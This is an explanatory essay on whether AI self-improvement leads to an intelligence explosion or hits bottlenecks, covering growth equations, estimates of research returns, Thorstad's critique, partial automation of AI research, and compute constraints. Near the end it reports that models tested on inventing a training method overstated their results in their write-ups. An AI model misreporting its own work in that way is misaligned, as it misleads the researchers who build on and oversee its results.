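# Whether AI progress will accelerate without limit or hit bottlenecks, and why economists leave the question to technologists

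## What would a singularity be, and what would a bottleneck be?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do part of the work of improving AI. Developers already use it to write code for new systems, look for better training methods and run experiments, and Ord (2026) reports in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the leading companies talk of handing over more and more of the job. Some people expect this loop to make progress ever faster, first in AI and then in the whole economy, and the extreme version of that expectation is called the singularity. Others expect the loop to hit a bottleneck, which is something AI cannot speed up, such as a slow experiment or a job that only a person can do. Both words have loose popular meanings but fairly exact ones in the equations that economists use for growth.

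### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops being well defined, as 1/x does at x = 0. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word to history. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea further back to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and expected the curve of progress to turn vertical by 2025 at the latest.

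Neither man had a mechanism for it. The statistician I. J. Good proposed one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge connected the word "Singularity" to Good's mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used it to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the world would be useless. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described the alternative, in which hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the increasingly complex design work, leaving the world with very powerful computers but no intelligence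 explosion.

Economists took up the idea of a singularity late. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) found very little about it in modern macroeconomics and warned fellow economists that his summary would read like science fiction. He restated the idea as a claim testable with data, that economic growth accelerates sharply once computing and AI pass some threshold. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguished two types of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite on any given date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which makes it the only one of the two that is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

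### Capability is not output

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a runaway increase in machine intelligence, while Nordhaus applied the term to economic growth. People often shift from one meaning to the other, and this causes much of the argument over AI and growth.

Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Output is what an economy produces, usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP), the value at constant prices of all the final goods and services sold in a year. Research yields better methods, which, together with computing power, raise capability. Output rises when firms and households put that capability to use, a process economists call diffusion.

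Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate these steps in their equations in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. On the research side, they track algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls. They report that the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. But efficiency can keep rising while capability stalls, if capability has a ceiling. They also distinguish the research AI could do from the research it does. People may still hold a job that AI could fully do at the same cost, because adoption is slow or the law requires a person.

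Capability can grow rapidly for decades without speeding up economic growth. Aghion and colleagues point out that machine computation speeds rose by a factor of about 10¹¹ after the Second World War, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Nordhaus's explanation is that an economy needs food, energy, labour and materials as well as information, and consumers "cannot eat the electronic output" of their phones. Arithmetic is a much narrower capability than those of present AI systems, so this precedent is only limited evidence about their effects, but it does show that such a gap is possible. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones now takes a similar view of AI. He accepts that capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, but expects them to add only modestly to economic growth over the medium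 term.

Doubling an economy's output has a clear meaning, but it is unclear what doubling intelligence would mean, and progress that accelerates when measured in one unit may be steady in another. Modellers often avoid this problem by studying efficiency, since getting the same result with half the computing power is clearly a doubling. Ord objects that they have then modelled an explosion in efficiency rather than in intelligence.

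### Four growth paths

Whatever the quantity, its growth can follow one of four broad paths.

Growth can level off at a plateau. Early on, the curve may be indistinguishable from steady exponential growth, because the ceiling has hardly any effect until the quantity gets near it.

A quantity can grow exponentially, by the same percentage every year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reports that technology has raised the effectiveness of labour in the developed world by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, a quantity doubles every 35 years.

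Growth can speed up once and then stay at the new rate. The standard example is the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to something over 2% a year, according to an earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's review. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, output would double about every 2.6 years. Economists call growth of roughly that speed, ten times today's, explosive growth, though the threshold is a convention. In an interview on the podcast *The Inside View*, Trammell suggested that 12% or 15% would already be far enough outside experience to count as transformative. Explosive growth need not involve a singularity, since output growing at a constant 30% a year never becomes infinite.

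The remaining path is acceleration towards a finite date, and here the equation helps:

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)

A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is how much it gains per unit of time, and k sets the speed. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^ε, so the long-run behaviour depends on the sign of ε (epsilon). If ε is positive, the growth rate rises with A. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, so each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before.

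If ε = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5, the third 6, the fourth 4.2, and so on. These times form a geometric series that sums to 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. The singularity is the date at the end of those 41 months, by which infinitely many doublings would have occurred.

| ε | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
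|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 12 months | 4 years | 23 years | 75 years |

All three cases start with the same 12-month doubling, so an observer in the first year would have trouble telling them apart. With ε = 0, growth is exponential. With ε = −0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, which Cunningham and colleagues call fizzling out. A still grows as the square of time and eventually passes any given level. It would plateau only if the equation included a ceiling.

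Acceleration does not always lead to a singularity. Ord shows that the equation above leaves out an intermediate case. If dA/dt equals A log(A), the result is a Type I explosion, in which A outgrows every exponential and its growth rate rises forever, yet A is finite on every date.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. In the example with ε = 0.5, A has grown about a million-fold after twenty doublings, a little over a day of the 41 months is left, and the next doubling has to happen in under nine hours. Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that a singularity requires it to shrink towards zero. Designing, training and testing a new AI system takes time, so some limit must bind first. The equation can therefore describe only part of the path, and something missing from it must take over before the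 date of the predicted singularity. How much A grows before then matters most, because a limit that binds after two doublings would leave a very different world from one that binds after twenty.

### How ideas get made

Steady exponential growth requires ε to be exactly 0, which looks like an implausible coincidence for an economy to maintain for two centuries. The usual explanation in economics starts from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

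dA/dt = kL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research runs in parallel. It is usually at most 1, because teams working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the researchers. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

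If L is fixed, this is the earlier equation with ε = −β, and growth slows toward zero when β is positive. That has not happened because L has kept growing. The growth rate of A is kL^λ/A^β, which stays constant only if A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of L. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r. With r = 0.5, research effort that grows by 4% a year sustains technological growth of 2% a year. In this account, exponential growth results from a continual increase in the number of researchers. AI might matter so much because L would rise with A if AI systems supplied the research effort, and the combined feedback may be strong enough to make ε positive.

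Jones's equation first described the technology of a whole economy, represented by the letter A. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) recounts how researchers have since applied the equation to single fields, including computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. In papers on AI, A often stands for the efficiency of AI software instead, so a finding about one A does not carry over to the other.

### Production, productivity and substitution

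For the economy as a whole, A usually means total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of capital and labour combined. It appears in the production function Y = A·F(K, L), a formula that gives output from inputs. Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is now all labour, not only research. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%. Weighting capital by one third and labour by two thirds, roughly their shares of income, gives combined input growth of 1.7%. The remaining 1.3% is TFP growth. Nordhaus reports the same average rate for American private business between 1949 and 2014. Because TFP is calculated as a residual, it includes the effects of better management and measurement errors as well as inventions.

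The shape of F determines what happens when one input becomes abundant and another does not. Economists summarise that shape with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. The figures below use the standard formula for a constant σ, with capital and labour weighted equally and labour fixed at 1.

| Capital | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
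|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, adding machines can at most double output, because labour becomes the bottleneck. With σ = 2, machines can replace the missing workers and output has no ceiling. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling either, though each extra machine adds less than the last. Nordhaus treats ease of substitution as the central question about an economic singularity. If information substitutes easily for everything else (σ above 1), growth rises, perhaps extremely fast. If it substitutes poorly, better computers eventually stop mattering to growth. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity between capital and labour at no more than 1. AI could raise that figure, since a machine that does whatever a worker does is a near-perfect substitute.

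A task is a weak link if production can't do without it and other tasks are poor substitutes for it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

Economists do not always use "bottleneck" this strictly. Aghion and colleagues use the word for three objections to singularities. Some essential task may resist automation. Some essential input may improve very little, perhaps because of physical law, as thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power plants. And good ideas may run out, in which case better researchers would still be searching the same limited supply. This third objection concerns β, while the other two concern a scarce input, and either problem can slow growth without the other. More researchers, human or artificial, can offset a high β for as long as their numbers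 keep growing, but they do little about a scarce input that they cannot replace.

An input can also become scarce partway through AI's progress. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the strength of the feedback, ε, can change as AI improves, whereas the textbook equation holds it constant. While the input is ample, ε may be positive and growth may accelerate. As the input becomes the limit, ε falls and the acceleration ends. Early acceleration is therefore poor evidence that a singularity will follow, though there may still be dramatic changes before a bottleneck binds.

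## Can AI research speed itself up without limit?

Good's intelligence explosion is a loop. AI systems look for better training methods and for ways to run a model with less computation. When they succeed, the same chips can run more copies of an equally capable model, and the extra copies work as researchers looking for further improvements. But each round also uses up some of the easier improvements and leaves the harder ones. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

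None of this requires new chips. People in the field therefore call the runaway version a software intelligence explosion.

### The condition for acceleration

Jones's equation for ideas already contains both forces:

dA/dt = kL^λ A^(1−β)

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how many AI researchers of a given standard a fixed amount of computing power can run. If AI systems do all the research, then research effort L is the computing power C available to run them multiplied by that efficiency:

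L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = k(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = kC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, kC^λ is a constant, and the equation has the familiar form dA/dt = kA^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ > β, or equivalently if r = λ/β > 1.

The threshold is easier to understand if r is read as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If λ = 1, researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work.

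If r = 1, each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency, and so doubles the number of AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes the same time as the last one and growth is exponential.

With r = 2, doubling cumulative research makes the workforce four times as large. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but there are four times as many researchers to do it, so it takes half the time. Here ε = 0.5, as in the path that reached a singularity after 41 months.

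With r = 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple before efficiency doubles. Each further doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the one before, with only twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes twice as long. If the first doubling took a year, five doublings would take 31 years.

Although r determines whether progress accelerates, how quickly it accelerates depends on ε, the difference between λ and β. If λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 12 months, the singularity is 15 years away. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives an upper bound on the waiting time, which for this equation is 1/(ε × today's growth rate). An r only just above 1 may therefore mean very little in practice. If ε = 0.01 and the first doubling again takes 12 months,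 the singularity is about 145 years away, long after something else would have intervened.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β rather than the ratio λ/β. Acceleration starts above 1 on either definition, so a mix-up is easy to miss. With λ = 1 and β = 2, λ/β is 0.5, while Ord's r is 0.

### Each trip round the loop takes time

In the equation, every improvement takes effect as soon as someone thinks of it. To allow for the generation time, Ord rebuilt the model in separate steps, one for each pass through the loop.

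Suppose every trip around the loop takes a month. Only twelve trips fit into a year and each adds a finite amount to A, so A may be enormous by the end of the year but is still finite, however large the returns. If each trip adds A² to A, A grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite on any date, whereas the same rule in the continuous equation would lead to a singularity. A singularity requires trips to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If they do, even adding the same small amount on each trip is enough.

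Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes only one, because the AI researchers now run twice as fast. The third takes six months, and so on, until the model reaches a singularity at the end of year four.

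Actual feedback loops in AI research vary widely in length. Inventing a successor to the machines that print today's chips takes decades, improving the long first stage of a model's training takes months, and redesigning the scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions) takes seconds. Ord expects the gains from redesigning the scaffold to run out quickly if the model inside it stays the same.

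Ord expects generation time to have a minimum, so growth would pass through several phases. While people do the research, efficiency grows exponentially. As AI takes over, each generation takes less time and the growth rate rises. This rise comes from machines replacing people, so it would happen whatever the value of r. Once machines run the whole loop as fast as it can go, growth could settle into a new, much steeper exponential, and later level off at some ceiling. Ord does not find this path reassuring, because even a tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of progress into each year.

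### Efficiency and intelligence

Ord's objection to modelling efficiency applies to the derivation above, where A is the number of copies and AI researchers never become more intelligent. The result may understate what AI could do, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. The fastest route presumably combines gains in efficiency and intelligence.

But more copies of a model are not always useful. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world. They know of no good data on how intelligence converts into research effort, or on whether being twice as smart is worth as much as having twice as many researchers. Accounting for intelligence could raise r, because smarter researchers may be worth far more than extra ones. It could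 also lower r if intelligence is put on the output side of the equation, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

A measure of AI can also become infinite without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system's score on some set of tasks rises from just under 100% to 100%. Similarly, unlimited efficiency would solve many problems, but a system might stay mediocre at tasks whose answers a computer can't check, because present training methods depend heavily on checkable answers.

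### Estimates of r

Estimating r requires data over time on efficiency (A) and research effort (L), but hardly anyone has recorded either. When both grow steadily, A grows r times as fast as L, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L.

Computer chess is the exception. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses records from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Stockfish's developers estimate how many rating points each adopted change adds, and the paper converts those points into an equivalent amount of computing power using a known relation between rating and thinking time. It measures research effort by the number of tests the developers run on proposed changes.

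There is much less data on other software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each of four fields, and measured research effort in each field by counting the people who published in it. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the same group, added language models. In one version they counted published papers. In another they used OpenAI's spending on computing power, which grew about 3.7-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and its staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year. If computing power gets two thirds of the weight, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts r at roughly 0.96.

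| Field | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision, reinforcement learning, logic solvers, linear programming | Authors publishing in the field | Medians above 1, none significantly |
| Language models | Published papers | Above 1, including the 90% interval |
| Language models | OpenAI's computing power and staff | About 0.96 |
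| Whole US economy | Economy-wide research effort | 0.25 to 0.32 |

The software estimates are all far above the estimate for the whole economy, but some are above the threshold of 1 and others are below it. Epoch AI gives the most weight to the chess estimate because it has the best data, and that estimate is below 1 by only slightly more than one standard error. The table therefore doesn't settle whether r exceeds 1 for AI software.

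The estimates of r could be too low or too high. Language models use ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", a design feature that owes much to work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work, and OpenAI's accounts leave out what the company learned from universities. Ho and Whitfill suspect that research effort grew more slowly outside the leading companies than inside them. If so, total effort grew more slowly than their figures for OpenAI imply, and the true r is higher. They also had to assume that efficiency has grown at a constant rate, on evidence they call quite weak. But if much of the improvement came from better training data, a software intelligence explosion is less likely.

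The condition r > 1 applies to the efficiency of *running* AI researchers, since that determines how many there are, but some of the series measure other quantities. Epoch AI's figures for computer vision measure the resources needed to train a system, and those for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) measure how much experience it needs.

Jones wrote the equation for an economy in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but a software intelligence explosion would multiply research effort many times over within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much work can be done in parallel, so with infinitely many researchers it predicts infinite progress immediately. But even the best researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Those experiments also need computing power. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power stayed fixed while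 AI researchers multiplied, the effective r could be about a third of the measured one, which would put all their estimates below 1.

They conclude that little more can be learned from statistical analysis of existing data, and propose experiments instead. A company could randomly assign computing budgets to its researchers and compare how much each group innovates, or test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Such experiments would be expensive, and only a handful of companies could run them at the largest scale.

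### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that these growth assumptions deserve much credence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against the strong claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes that this growth would follow.

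His central argument is that ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 even though the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, because the industry kept adding labour and capital.

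Thorstad argues that running out of easy ideas is "a feature of problems, not agents", so it would affect AI researchers too. He is surely right, since any sensible researcher, human or artificial, makes the easy discoveries first.

But falling research productivity only means that β is greater than zero. For a software intelligence explosion to fizzle out, β has to be greater than λ, which is a much stronger condition. Moore's law is a good place to see the difference. At one doubling every two years, chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Progress stayed steady while research productivity fell 18-fold, so research effort must have risen about 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Twenty-one doublings out for four doublings in gives an r of about 5. Thorstad's own example of ideas getting harder to find is therefore one in which r was far above the threshold.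 (That says little about r for AI software, and the chip industry needed new factories as well as researchers.)

Thorstad also argues that even a mild decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the AI workforce compounds too. If β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, then after ten doublings of efficiency, each further percentage gain requires four times as much effective research. But there are also 1,024 times as many AI researchers, who do 32 times as much effective research after accounting for duplicated work, so progress is eight times as fast as at the start.

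Thorstad's objection to extrapolation is stronger. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended the claim that skill at designing intelligent systems always rises at least in proportion to the designer's own intelligence. Chalmers cites Alan Turing, who in his view was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when few of the easy discoveries had been made. It cannot show that the relationship will hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Forecasters made a similar mistake in 1960 when they extrapolated accelerating population growth to an infinite world population by 2026.

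The same objection applies to every estimate of r in the table, since each comes from a limited period of mostly human research. Ord reaches much the same conclusion mathematically. Whether a process reaches a singularity depends on the whole curve relating progress to capability, so measuring only part of the curve cannot confirm a singularity or rule one out. This weakens the sceptics' case too, since an r of 0.83 today would be some evidence against an explosion but would not rule out a later one.

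Thorstad's argument from performance is weaker. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people believe. This is a good reason not to equate computing power with intelligence, but whether gains are "linear" depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so a player whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. The length of task that AI systems can complete is now an obvious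 candidate, though it is one of the measures that could become infinite at perfect reliability.

His remaining points concern bottlenecks, physical limits and the burden of proof. Physical limits determine where an explosion would stop, but a lot could happen first. The burden of proof depends on the claim. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher who takes the possibility seriously, has a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad is right to ask for extraordinary evidence for that, but it would take much less evidence to support the claim that AI research will run several times faster than it used to for a few years.

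### How much of the loop is closed

In the equation L = CA, AI does all the research, but at present people still do much of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the speed of the rise is probably more informative than the exact figure.

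Partial automation weakens the feedback. Suppose AI labour has a weight of s in research effort and human labour has the rest, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. Doubling AI efficiency then multiplies research effort by 2^s instead of 2, and the condition for acceleration becomes s × r > 1. If s were 0.26, r would have to exceed about 3.8. Nobody knows whether leading 26% of the work translates into a weight of 0.26, but the required r falls as s rises, so feedback that is too weak to sustain acceleration today might be strong enough once AI does nearly all the work.

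In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its own assessment of the company in November. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no strong diminishing returns so far. However, we would also expect these results in Ord's middle phase, when machines are replacing people, so we can't tell from them what happens once there are no more people to replace.

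Coding is the part of research where AI is most advanced. Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It is harder to automate what researchers call taste, the ability to choose a good problem, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The Next Web also describes an internal test in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

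In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of taste separately from coding. They set eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The system under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same separate AI model wrote and ran the code in every attempt. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

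The measure was the computing time a system needed to match a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Taste matters for the loop because it multiplies computing power. A researcher who needs half as many experiments can get the same results with half the computing time.

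Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring speed, and found that these have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 with no acceleration. The newest models reach a human expert's result much sooner than their predecessors did, but their scores have not risen beyond it at the same pace. The choice of measure strongly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the probability that improving taste alone would produce a singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes that the recent trend will continue and that eight small problems represent research at the leading companies.

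The problems in TasteVal came ready-made, with a numerical score and quick feedback. Choosing which problem to work on is a separate skill that is hard to test. Anthropic built a benchmark that asks models to choose between research proposals in 92 pairs, and estimated that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels only 77% of the time.

AI does worse when it has to come up with the method itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could find an innovation that improved performance as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention they had never seen. In this training technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models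 also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a serious problem when later research builds on those results.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome from two case studies. Agents had six days and a large computing budget to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper, whose human authors then judged the work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

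These failures are consistent with TasteVal if research is made up of separate skills. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI can do each, on a scale from 0 to 5. A research loop that runs without people needs high ratings on every task its progress depends on. A system could be superhuman at designing experiments and still need a person to supply ideas worth testing. It is hard to judge how long that need will last, because one test covered only one invention, the other covered only two papers, and newer models than the ones that failed are already in use.

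## Could scarce computing power and slow experiments hold AI research back?

An AI researcher needs computing power, or compute, to test a promising idea for training. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but nobody can quickly multiply the chips. The main technical objection to a software intelligence explosion is therefore that there would be plenty of AI researchers but too little compute to test their ideas.

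*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single company could run about 20 million AI researchers. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. On one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction and assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. Since the leading companies employ thousands of researchers, even the low estimate of 2 million would mean roughly a thousand times as much thinking.

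They also calculate that fully automated research could make progress ten times as fast as today's within about 17 months, but they leave out any limit on compute or data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also leaves compute for experiments out of its model, but warns that it could be a bottleneck.

### A thousand times as much thinking

To include experiments, let research effort F depend on thinking (L) and on compute for experiments (X):

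F = [γX^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight γ (gamma) measures how much compute matters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and thinking. F replaces research effort in Jones's equation. Suppose L and X have equal weight, and L grows a thousandfold while X stays at 1.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the thinking | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
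| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 266 | None |

With σ = 0.5, even unlimited thinking only doubles research effort, because all the new ideas have to be tested on the same chips. With σ = 2, careful thought can replace most experiments. With σ = 1, research effort has no ceiling, but a thousandfold increase in thinking raises it only 32-fold, or tenfold if compute has two thirds of the weight.

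An elasticity of 0.9 does not fully support either side. It implies a ceiling, so the acceleration has to end, but research effort still rises 17-fold on the way and could rise much further. Whether σ is above or below 1 determines what happens in the very long run, but how far below 1 it is matters more for the next few years.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for a software explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar r > 1. If σ equals 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 3 when compute has two thirds of the weight. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

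### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to price changes between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy a lot more compute per employee. If the relative price changes by 1%, the percentage change in compute per employee is an estimate of σ.

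They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this evidence, compute and thinking are good substitutes, so scarce compute would not prevent an explosion.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models, rather than just more compute, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu ran a second version in which the input was the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, measured as its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

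The same decade of spending supports opposite conclusions because the two versions use different prices. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, as happens with substitutes. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs were growing so quickly. Companies still spent a rising share of their money on these experiments, as buyers do when they can't replace something that has become more expensive.

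There are good reasons to distrust both numbers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method depends only on changes, but there is little evidence that it did.

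The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. With only the data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with a value below 1. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across these checks. They also point out that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but doing so changed it completely.

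The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to learn more is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little and doubling both would add a lot, thinking and compute are complements.

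### Ways round the shortage

The most direct way around scarce computing power is to run smaller experiments. Researchers already train series of small models and extrapolate the results to large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, a company can run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these extrapolations.

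Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind does not change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the number of useful experiments once, and then the amount of thinking again grows faster than the number of experiments. To keep up, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at learning from small tests. But some important methods show little of their value in small tests, so a company that ran only small tests might throw away its best ideas. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency in the first stage of training has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale.

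AI researchers could also choose their experiments better. The TasteVal results suggest that they already do, at least on small problems that fit on one chip. Such gains raise X in the equation as well as L. They have a limit, since nobody can do better than picking the most informative experiment every time. The limit is unknown, but doubling every three months would reach most limits fairly soon.

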